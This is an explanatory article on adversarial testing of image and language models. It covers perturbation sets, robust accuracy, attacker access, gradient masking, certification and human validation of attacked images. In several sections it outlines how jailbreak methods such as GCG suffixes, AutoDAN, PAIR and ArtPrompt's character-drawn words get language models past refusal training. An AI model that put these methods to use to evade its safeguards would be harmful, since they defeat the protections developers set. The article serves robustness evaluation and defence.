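# Types of input perturbation in adversarial testing, and what each type reveals about a model

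## What an adversarial test measures

In an adversarial test, someone deliberately changes an input to see whether an AI model then gives a wrong output. The change, called a perturbation, might be to shift the brightness of some pixels slightly, rotate a photograph, misspell a word, reword a request, or alter a program without breaking it. Some testers worry about real attackers, such as spammers and malware authors, who alter inputs every day. Others want to know whether a model that scores well on ordinary data gets its answers for the right reasons. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language.

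### Models as functions

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns one of ten digits. In symbols, the classifier is f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores usually change smoothly, so a tiny change to one pixel slightly changes the score for "7", even when the returned label stays the same.

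A loss function combines the scores and the correct answer into a single number, which is low when the model scores the correct answer well above the others and high when it scores another answer higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers written θ, until the average loss on the training data is low. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and change the input until the loss is high. The gradient of the loss gives the change in loss for a small increase in each pixel, so the attacker can use it to decide whether to raise or lower each one.

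A language model is also a function. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the model maps the sequence of tokens to a probability for every possible next token. Repeatedly picking a token, appending it and running the model again produces a whole response. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot move one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad" as they could between two pixel values. The output is open-ended, so the tester also needs a rule for what counts as failure. For a factual question, failure may be a wrong answer. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, failure is complying with one, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak.

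### From spam filters to invisible changes

Attackers were fooling classifiers years before the term "adversarial examples" came into use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that adversaries manipulate data to evade spam, fraud and intrusion detectors, whose performance can fall quickly once an adversary learns how they work. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers of the time misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. It also describes early research attacks on linear filters, which targeted the words with the largest weights first so that a few edits would be enough and the message would stay readable.

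In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients could guide such attacks. Biggio and colleagues, who worked in security, wanted to evade malware and spam detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change that would flip a label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected the background or the object's shape to change noticeably. On the image network AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and the network labelled the altered pictures shown in the paper "ostrich".

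The term "adversarial example" first appeared in that paper, and many readers came to treat a small, invisible change as part of its meaning. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined the examples by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of images from the dataset. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules: draw a test image at random, allow any change up to a fixed size, and look for an error. The narrow meaning is still in use, as in the opening lines of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

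Testing with small perturbations spread partly because it avoids new labelling. To mark a model's answer on a new image, a tester has to know the correct answer, and human labelling is slow and expensive. If the change to an existing image is small enough, the original label still applies. Goodfellow calls this kind of test a toy game, useful for basic research, and considers it a misconception that perturbations ought to be imperceptible. He would rather test on every possible input, if someone could label them all.

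By then Goodfellow and several co-authors had moved to a broader definition. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input doesn't have to be an altered version of a clean original. Goodfellow counts his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. He judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too, and he counts an input as adversarial even if it fails to fool the model.

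For someone running a test, it works better to define adversarial examples by intent than by success, because the error rate should be calculated over all attacks, including those that fail. If only successful attacks counted, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, still defines an adversarial example by success, as a modified sample that "induces misclassification or misbehavior".

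### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy asks more: the model has to be right on every permitted version of an input to earn credit for it. In its ideal form it is

$$R(f,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right].$$

Here f is the model and n is the number of test inputs. The i-th input is xᵢ, and its correct answer is yᵢ. S(xᵢ) is the perturbation set, which contains every version of xᵢ that the test allows, including xᵢ itself, and x′ is any member of that set. The bracketed term is 1 if the model answers x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so the minimum over the set is 0 if the model fails on any version. The formula assumes that yᵢ is the correct answer for everything in S(xᵢ), which the tester has to check.

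Testers can't try every version in practice, so they run an attack and report robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model gets right on every version the attack found. They may also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that caused the intended failure. The two figures need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a tester attacks only those 900 and makes the model misclassify 600 of them. Robust accuracy is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, while the attack success rate is 600 out of 900, or about 67%.

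In a random-noise test, the tester adds a random disturbance to each input and averages the results, so rare failures hardly affect the score. If one in ten million versions of an image fools the model, that image will almost surely count as fully correct in the noise test but as a failure in robust accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues measured this gap on MNIST. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a small network with two hidden layers, while changes crafted for the same network, with an average size of 0.058, caused it to misclassify every input. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet classification was still right 51% of the time.

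A linear score shows how this can happen. Suppose all 784 pixels have the same weight w and each can move up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √784 = 28 times εw. An attacker who chooses every pixel's direction can move the score by 784 times εw, which is 28 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this to be the main cause of their weakness to adversarial perturbations.

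A good score under noise supports a claim about how a model handles noisy inputs, such as images from a poor camera, but it is little evidence of what errors a thorough search would find.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, but can usually send inputs and see the outputs. Some black-box attackers see the score for every label, while others see only the winning label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

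An attacker can even do without queries by training a substitute model and attacking that, since the attack often also works on the real target. In an experiment by Liu and co-authors that Goodfellow reproduces, images built to fool four networks at once left a fifth network, which was not used to build them, with an accuracy between 0% and 6%.

The attacker's access to the model can change the result a good deal. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported that their best defended network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, had 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran and above 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. As Goodfellow complains, authors use "black box" for quite different arrangements, so they should report the number of queries and the kind of output the attacker saw with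 each result.

The result also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. An intruder trying to get past a building's face recognition system, for example, needs it to misidentify them as someone with access. Targeted attacks are harder, so a low success rate for them does not show that untargeted attacks would fail.

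### Why a failed search is weak evidence

An attack that finds an error shows that the model is not robust on that input, provided the correct answer has not changed. If the attack finds no error, the model may be robust there or the search may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure and may be well above it.

Biggio and Roli describe a case in which an unsuitable attack made a model look robust. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. They attributed this "surprising robustness" to the detector's nonlinear design, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. A gradient-based attack by Biggio and his co-authors soon evaded nonlinear classifiers of this kind, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such PDF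 detectors were vulnerable.

A defence sometimes hides the gradient that an attacker uses to find errors without fixing the errors, an effect known as gradient masking. Suppose a model stops reporting probabilities and gives only its top label. A tiny change to the input now usually leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, but the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. OpenAI explains that an attacker can get around this by training a smooth substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting images against the original model.

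An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, including tricks of this sort. A defence ought to withstand adaptive attacks, because a real attacker can study a deployed defence and respond to it. Defences tested only against weaker attacks have a poor record. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported, and Vassilev and colleagues cite another study that circumvented 13 with adaptive attacks. Gilmer's group also offers a simple check on an evaluation. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a model appears more robust under white-box attack than under black-box attack, the evaluation is flawed.

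A certificate is a different kind of evidence, a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set alters the model's output. One way to get this proof is formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations mathematically but takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Another is randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with one that returns the most likely answer under added Gaussian noise, then derives a radius within which that answer cannot change. It scales to large image datasets, but it usually certifies only some of the test inputs and lowers accuracy somewhat. A model can be provably stable in a wrong answer, so certification is compared with robust accuracy by counting only the inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

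A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. If a model still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under an attack, and a certificate covers 35 of them for the same model, its true robust accuracy on that set is between 35% and 60%. Narrowing this range is hard because finding the exact worst case for size-limited changes is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every network.

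### The perturbation set is part of the claim

The best-known defence makes the dependence on the set plain. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues treat it as a single optimisation problem, which for n training examples reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(\theta,x',y_i).$$

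The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the version x′ of an input xᵢ, within the allowed set S(xᵢ), that makes the loss L largest given the correct answer yᵢ. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters θ that keep this worst loss low on average over the training examples. Because S is part of the formula, the model trains only on altered inputs that S allows. The method takes a lot of computation, because each round of training needs new attacks, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

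Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. A year later, despite many attempts by other researchers, nobody had broken that defence within those rules. Gilmer and colleagues instead left the digit and a narrow margin around it alone and allowed any change to the background. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

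Neither result contradicts the 89%, because the two tests used different sets. A certificate also holds only for the set named in its proof. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by how freely they may choose an input, from undetectable changes to anything at all, and a model can do well against one class and fail against another. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete unless it states the allowed changes, the attacker's access and the attacks tried. Others can check or refute a claim such as "This network classifies 89% of MNIST test digits correctly when an attacker with full access may shift each pixel by up to 0.3, under the strongest attacks tried so far."

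## Describing an attack by what it changes

Testers need an exact way to describe the changes that a test allows, and attack names don't help much because one attack can have many names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 932 papers on attacks against language models and found 29 names for one attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). After merging such duplicates, they counted 2,521 distinct attacks among 6,366 mentions.

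Six questions, taken in this order, are enough to describe most attacks:

1. Where does the attacker make the change: in the pixel values of an image, its geometry, the characters or tokens of a text, the wording and framing of a whole text, or the code of a program?
2. Which operations may the attacker use there?
3. How does the tester measure the size of the change, and how large may it be?
4. What has to stay the same?
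5. Does the attacker make a separate change for each input, or one change that has to work on many?
6. How does the attacker find the change: at random, by trying variants and keeping the best, by following gradients, or by having a person or another model write it?

Every change to an image alters pixel values, and every change to a text alters characters, so the tester should record the location of a change by what the attacker chooses. Someone who rotates a photograph chooses one angle, even though nearly every pixel changes. A tester who records this as a pixel change will also get its size wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by the standard pixel-based measures.

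*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists four operations on text: replacing, inserting, deleting and reordering tokens. For replacement, the tester also has to say where the new tokens come from. The attacker might use common typing errors, look-alike characters, a thesaurus, a language model's suggestions or word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together. "Fast" and "slow" occur in similar contexts, so an attacker who picks a close neighbour can easily reverse the meaning of a sentence.

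*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) divides perturbations into constraint and optimised ones, according to how the tester treats size. For a constraint perturbation, the tester fixes a budget and looks for any error within it, which gives an accuracy for that budget. For an optimised perturbation, the tester looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives a distance for each input. The paper discusses both under the heading "perturbation type", so it's worth checking what a paper means by the phrase.

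Whether a change is allowed can depend on what has to stay the same. In an example from Roth and colleagues, an attacker wants an English-to-German translation system to produce "22°C" from the text "Save me it's over 100°F", and succeeds by changing 100 to 102. This edit is invalid if the meaning must not change, because the temperature is different, but it is allowed if the text only has to look normal to a reader. The translation is wrong under either rule, since the altered text still doesn't contain that temperature.

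*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) treats every attack as a constrained optimisation problem together with a method for solving it approximately. Location, operations, size, scope and what must stay the same define the problem, and the search method solves it. A better search method finds more of the errors that the problem allows, without changing which errors it allows.

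### One change for many inputs

In most attacks the change is made to measure for one input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small pattern can make a classifier get most natural images wrong, and that the same pattern often works on other networks too. The attacker looks for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out in nearly this form:

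$$\|v\|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

Here ‖v‖ is the size of the pattern, ε is the budget, μ is the distribution that the images come from, and ρ is the share of images the attacker hopes to fool. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that patterns no larger than 4% of the size of the image fooled the leading classifiers of the time on about 80% of images or more. About 2,000 training images were enough to find a pattern that fooled a classifier on at least half of images. This "fooling rate" counts every image whose predicted label changes, including those the model had already misclassified, so it differs from the loss of accuracy.

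A good score against universal changes says little about changes made for each input. Suppose V is the set of patterns the test allows. Then

$$\min_{v\in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+v)=y_i\right]\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{v\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+v)=y_i\right].$$

The left side is accuracy under the worst single pattern, and the right side is robust accuracy as defined earlier. The inequality holds because an attacker who can choose a different pattern for each image can also use the universal pattern on every image. The gap can be wide. With two test images, A and B, if one pattern fools the model only on A and another only on B, accuracy under the worst single pattern is 50%, while robust accuracy is 0%.

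Universal changes also exist for text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that cause a chosen output when added to any input. When a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, such triggers cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence does follow.

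An attack's scope doesn't determine how natural the change looks or how much access to the model the attacker needs. Wallace and colleagues used gradients and got triggers that read as gibberish, while *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) aims for triggers that read naturally. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds a universal image pattern from black-box queries alone. Assion and colleagues describe a middle case, contextual scope, in which the same change has to work across one kind of situation, such as traffic scenes in snow. Broad scope matters most to attackers who can't see the input in advance. For example, someone who puts a patch on a roadside object may not know which model a passing car runs, as *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes.

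### Three published schemes

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what must stay the same and by who chooses the starting input. In their two strictest classes, the attacker must start from a given input drawn from the data. An indistinguishable perturbation must be undetectable to a person. A content-preserving perturbation can be obvious, but a picture of a particular person, for example, must still clearly show that person.

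In the other three classes, the attacker may build an input from scratch. A non-suspicious input only has to look real to a human. A content-constrained input has to carry some payload. For example, a picture might have to show a cat, though any cat will do, and malware must still work. An unconstrained input can be anything. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

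These classes describe an attacker's situation well, but a tester still has to choose the operations and set a limit. Cropping a photograph, drawing a line across it and repainting its background can all preserve the content, and a model may withstand one and fail on another. Papers on defences usually require the change in pixel values to be small, a rule that doesn't fit any of the classes well. It comes closest to the indistinguishable class, but Gilmer and colleagues consider pixel distance a poor proxy for what people notice.

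*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library for attacks on text models and breaks each attack into four parts. The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded, the constraints determine whether a changed text is valid, the transformation generates candidate changes, and the search method selects among them. In one example, the TextFooler attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and a sentiment classifier goes from 99% positive to 100% negative. The goal is to produce any wrong label, and the constraints require the same part of speech and a similar sentence meaning. The transformation swaps a word for one with a similar vector, and the search tries the most influential words first.

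In TextAttack, Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from such parts. Roth and colleagues adopted the idea because many attacks differ in only one part, so a scheme that classifies whole attacks can put an attack in a different category after a trivial change to it. However, TextAttack covers only text and has no separate part for scope. It also groups limits on size with requirements about meaning as constraints, although a change can easily meet one and break the other. For example, adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that can reverse its meaning.

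Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They describe their scheme for predictive models as independent of the kind of data. An invisible change to a photograph and printed spectacle frames worn to fool a face recognition system are both evasion attacks, so they fall into the same category if the attacker's goal and access are the same. The scheme suits a risk assessment, but a tester can't use it to choose which changes to try.

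Their list of techniques for jailbreaking language models includes some kinds of change, such as encodings and transformations of characters, words or whole prompts, but only under manual methods. The list also has categories for optimisation-based attacks and attacks run by another model, which describe how someone found the prompt. An encoded prompt that another model came up with would belong in two categories.

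### Nine attacks in one table

The table lists answers to the six questions for nine attacks. AutoDAN and PAIR are automated jailbreak methods that write whole prompts. A polymorphic virus changes its code from copy to copy. "No edit limit" means the attack can change any amount of the text.

| Attack | Where | Operation | Size limit | Must stay the same | Scope | How found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
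| Pixel shifts on MNIST | Pixel values | Raise or lower any pixel | 0.3 per pixel | The digit | One input | Gradients |
| Universal image pattern | Pixel values | Add a fixed pattern | Small share of the image's size | What the image shows | Most inputs | Optimisation on sample images |
| Pirated video stream | Framing and geometry | Crop, add a border, re-film | What viewers tolerate | A watchable match | One broadcast | By hand |
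| TextFooler | Words | Swap for a similar word | Word-vector distance | Part of speech, sentence meaning | One input | Search, influential words first |
| GCG | Tokens | Add a string | Length of the string | The original request | One request or many | Gradients |
| Word drawn in characters | Characters | Replace a word with a drawing | No edit limit | Meaning of the request | One request | A rule set in advance |
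| AutoDAN | Whole prompt | Reword and recombine | No edit limit | The request | One request | Genetic algorithm |
| PAIR | Whole prompt | Write a new version | No edit limit | The request | One request | Another language model |
| Polymorphic virus | Program code | Encrypt and vary the code | None | What the program does | One copy | Random variation |

### A word drawn in characters

*ArtPrompt* (2024) describes a jailbreak that replaces a word likely to trigger a refusal with a picture of that word made of keyboard characters. This takes many character edits, because a short word becomes several lines of symbols, but it doesn't change the meaning of the request. Vassilev and colleagues call the semantic distance between the original and altered prompts "precisely zero" and conclude that a chatbot should treat them the same.

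The attack is a token edit with a very large budget, according to the six questions. The attacker replaces one word and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and the result is not fluent enough to count as a rewrite. A tester who had limited edit distance would have excluded the attack, perhaps without noticing.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that screen language-model traffic, instead sorts jailbreaks by how they are generated. Its obfuscation category groups character drawings with encodings, rare languages and adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt. This grouping makes sense for testing a filter that has to catch disguised or garbled text. But these attacks do different things to the request, since a drawing hides a word while a suffix leaves the whole request readable.

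The distance of zero also assumes that the reader recognises the drawing. *ASCIIBench* (2025) explains that the symbols in character art work as shapes, not as units of language. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which language models scored 8% on reasoning tasks with character art and people scored 94%. ArtPrompt depended on this weakness. The models often failed to recognise the drawn word but could still guess it from the rest of the prompt. A newer model may read such drawings much better.

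When a model doesn't comply, it may have read the drawn word and refused, or it may not have understood the request. Only the first would be evidence that its safety training worked. The tester can tell these apart by asking the same model to read drawings of harmless words.

### Readable prompts in a token-level group

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six jailbreak defences, classes GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as token-level attacks and contrasts them with semantic ones. GCG clearly fits this class, because it uses gradients to build a string of tokens that usually makes no sense to a reader. AutoDAN and PAIR are harder to place. *AutoDAN* (2023) starts from an existing jailbreak prompt and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each round and recombines them. PAIR has one language model write prompts and revise them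 according to how the target responds.

Other researchers classify PAIR differently. The paper that introduced it, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), separates token-based from prompt-based attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls GCG's output token-level and PAIR's prompt-level, and *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) lists PAIR among attacks that search for coherent prompts. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term "prompt-level" to prompts that language-model agents propose and refine.

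Pratap and colleagues argue that all three methods produce attacks with the same features: the harmful part is a short, identifiable stretch of text, the text is statistically unusual, and small edits tend to break the attack. To support the second point, they cite a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, though this figure covers only GCG. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

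Their own definition of a semantic jailbreak requires the prompt to be fluent, with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and to contain no short stretch whose removal would make the attack fail. A PAIR prompt could well meet both conditions. A drawing made of text characters preserves the meaning but fails the first condition, so an attack can keep the meaning intact without being "semantic" under this definition.

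GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all use a program to search for the prompt. Iyer and colleagues list all three as methods of generating attacks, then use a separate table to sort the resulting prompts by what they do. They file GCG under gradient-based optimisation, but the suffix it produces under obfuscation. When a paper reports that a defence stops "token-level attacks", the reader therefore needs to see which attacks it means before concluding anything about fluent prompts.

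### How search effort gets mistaken for type

Suppose every random typo has a 2% chance of fooling a model, independently of the others. A tester who tries one typo per input will report an attack success rate of 2%, while one who tries 100 per input will report 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the model and the perturbation set are the same. If the first tester then compares typos with synonyms, using a thorough search for the synonyms, the typos will look harmless because so few were tried.

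Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small sentiment classifier that was right 77.3% of the time on unaltered text. Two of the attacks were of largely the same type, since both swap, delete and insert characters, but accuracy fell to 59.0% under Pruthi's attack and to 23.5% under DeepWordBug. Pruthi's attack limits how many words it may alter, while DeepWordBug limits the edit distance and ranks words by influence before it starts.

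Knowing more about the model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. HotFlip, which chooses word swaps using gradients, left the same classifier at 64.6%. TextFooler, which swaps words without gradients, took it down to 2.2%. HotFlip limits the number of words it can change, while the library's version of TextFooler does not, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither number measures how vulnerable the model is to word swaps in general.

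Attacks that use the same search method can belong to different types. Eight of the 16 attacks in the library rank words by importance and then change them greedily, but their changes range from single characters to whole words, and one only deletes. Six attacks make the same word-vector swap but use three different search methods among them.

A string copied from an old GCG paper and a string optimised for weeks against the model under test are also the same type of change. *BELLS-O* excludes prompts from gradient searches and attacking models because they are tied to the model they were made for, but it still includes adversarial suffixes. A low success rate for ready-made suffixes doesn't show what a fresh search would find.

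To compare perturbation types, a tester should test each type with the same access to the model and the same number of queries. The comparison will still be imperfect, because some sets of allowed changes are harder to search than others. When comparing search methods, the tester should keep the allowed changes fixed.

### Starting from what a real attacker can change

Gilmer and colleagues advise anyone working on security to start from an actual system and its attackers. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and may shut down any that match. Any wrong answer will do for the pirate, so the attack is untargeted. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. Real pirates crop the video, surround it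 with a larger background or film a television screen.

A tester can work out most of the test's design from this description. The pirate changes the framing and geometry of the video. These changes can grow until viewers stop watching, and a panel of viewers would measure that limit better than a formula over pixels. Each change has to keep working for the whole broadcast. The pirate probably gets few attempts, since a failed one may end the stream, so a handful of simple changes is more realistic than a long search. A test that allowed only invisible pixel shifts would include none of the changes these pirates are known to make.

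The changes an attacker can make depend on who will see the input. Suppose someone banned from a building wants to get past its face recognition cameras while guards watch the entrance. The disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, or the guards will step in. It doesn't have to resemble the attacker's own face, because the guards have never seen it. The disguised face is a non-suspicious input, so a limit on its distance from an original photograph would be irrelevant.

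Evidence from real attacks also suggests that attackers use simple changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The samples include only cases the detector was unsure about, so they can't show which attacks went unnoticed.

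In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and they found no convincing case. Attackers may benefit from subtlety, since it can give them deniability or let them use an attack for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a more visible one or start from a different input. In a common example from the literature, someone alters a stop sign very slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. The same person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at any angle and in any light.

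This is a strong objection to the security argument for studying tiny changes, though it rests on a search that found no examples, and a new application could still provide one. It does not affect the other reasons for studying them. Errors that an optimiser finds are still errors, and Gilmer and colleagues consider them worth removing where possible. Much of the early research had no security aim. Goodfellow values such tests as basic research and adds that their findings may later matter for security.

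Researchers have to test whether progress on small changes carries over to larger ones. In 2018, the best defences optimised the small-change score more or less directly and did not seem to help against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of content-preserving changes, keeping at least one family out of training, and testing the finished model on it.

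## Setting the size limit and checking the correct answer

Testers measure robust accuracy by comparing a model's answers on changed inputs with the original labels, so the score is fair only if the changes don't alter the correct answers. They usually rely on a size limit to ensure this. If the limit is too generous, an attack could turn a picture of a horse into one that anyone would call a dog, and testers would still score "horse" as correct and "dog" as wrong.

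### Sensitivity and invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of failure using a labelling oracle, written O. The oracle is an idealised judge that gives every input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ ("cannot tell") if a person could not label it. In an experiment, a panel of people stands in for the oracle.

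Take an input x that the model f classifies correctly, and a changed version x* within the budget, so that ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The two failures are

$$\text{sensitivity:}\quad f(x^*)\neq f(x)\ \text{ while }\ O(x^*)=O(x),$$

$$\text{invariance:}\quad f(x^*)=f(x)\ \text{ while }\ O(x^*)\neq O(x)\ \text{ and }\ O(x^*)\neq\bot .$$

A model has a sensitivity failure when it changes an answer it should have kept, and an invariance failure when it keeps an answer it should have changed. Ordinary adversarial tests check only for sensitivity failures and assume that the condition on O holds.

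Whether they may do so depends on the smallest change that gives an input a new correct label,

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where y is the original label. If ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every test input, no allowed change can turn one class into another. If it is larger for some inputs, even a perfect model cannot score 100%. A model that agreed with the oracle everywhere would have a robust accuracy, marked against the original labels, of

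$$R(O,S)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\varepsilon^*(x_i)>\varepsilon\right].$$

Any model that scores higher than the right-hand side must be giving outdated labels to some changed inputs.

### People score about 90% on the best-known image test

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why nobody had solved the CIFAR10 benchmark after a decade of work. Each colour value in a CIFAR10 photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit allows each value to change by up to 8, written ε = 8/255. The best models of the time scored about 71%.

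The group trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic images and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size and the amount and quality of training data. Their best network, with settings chosen using these formulas, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered images. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power.

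To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong under attack. Three researchers from the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled each one and marked their confidence as low or high. The three researchers then labelled the unaltered versions, since some CIFAR10 photographs are hard to recognise even without an attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

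Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show another class. The remaining images showed no clear object.

The average person would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming that people label the other 7,371 images correctly. The network scores 26 points below 100% and 17 points below this human estimate, so over a third of its apparent gap comes from images that people get wrong too.

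The human figure is rough because there were only three raters, all from the team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. For the 7,371 images that the network got right, nobody searched for a change that would alter what people see. Even so, the 727 invalid images imply that a model that saw every image as the raters did would score at most about 93%, apart from lucky guesses. A score of 97% on this benchmark would therefore be a reason to look for invariance failures.

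When Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49%. This score may be slightly too high. An attack stops once it has fooled the network, so some of the dropped images may also have had a valid version that would have fooled it. Rerunning the attack and accepting only valid images would resolve this uncertainty, but people would have to check images during the search.

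Scores have hardly changed since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the CIFAR10 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard. None of them is newer than 2024, and the most robust scores 75.28%. The budget has not changed either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) finds the same problem with that budget. It shows an attack within 8/255 that makes a house look like a road, and argues that benchmarks should not count such a case as a success for the attacker. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected attacked images much more easily at 8/255 than at smaller budgets. That experiment did not test whether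 the attacks changed what people saw in the images, since someone can notice that a picture looks odd and still see a horse in it.

### Digits that change within the limit

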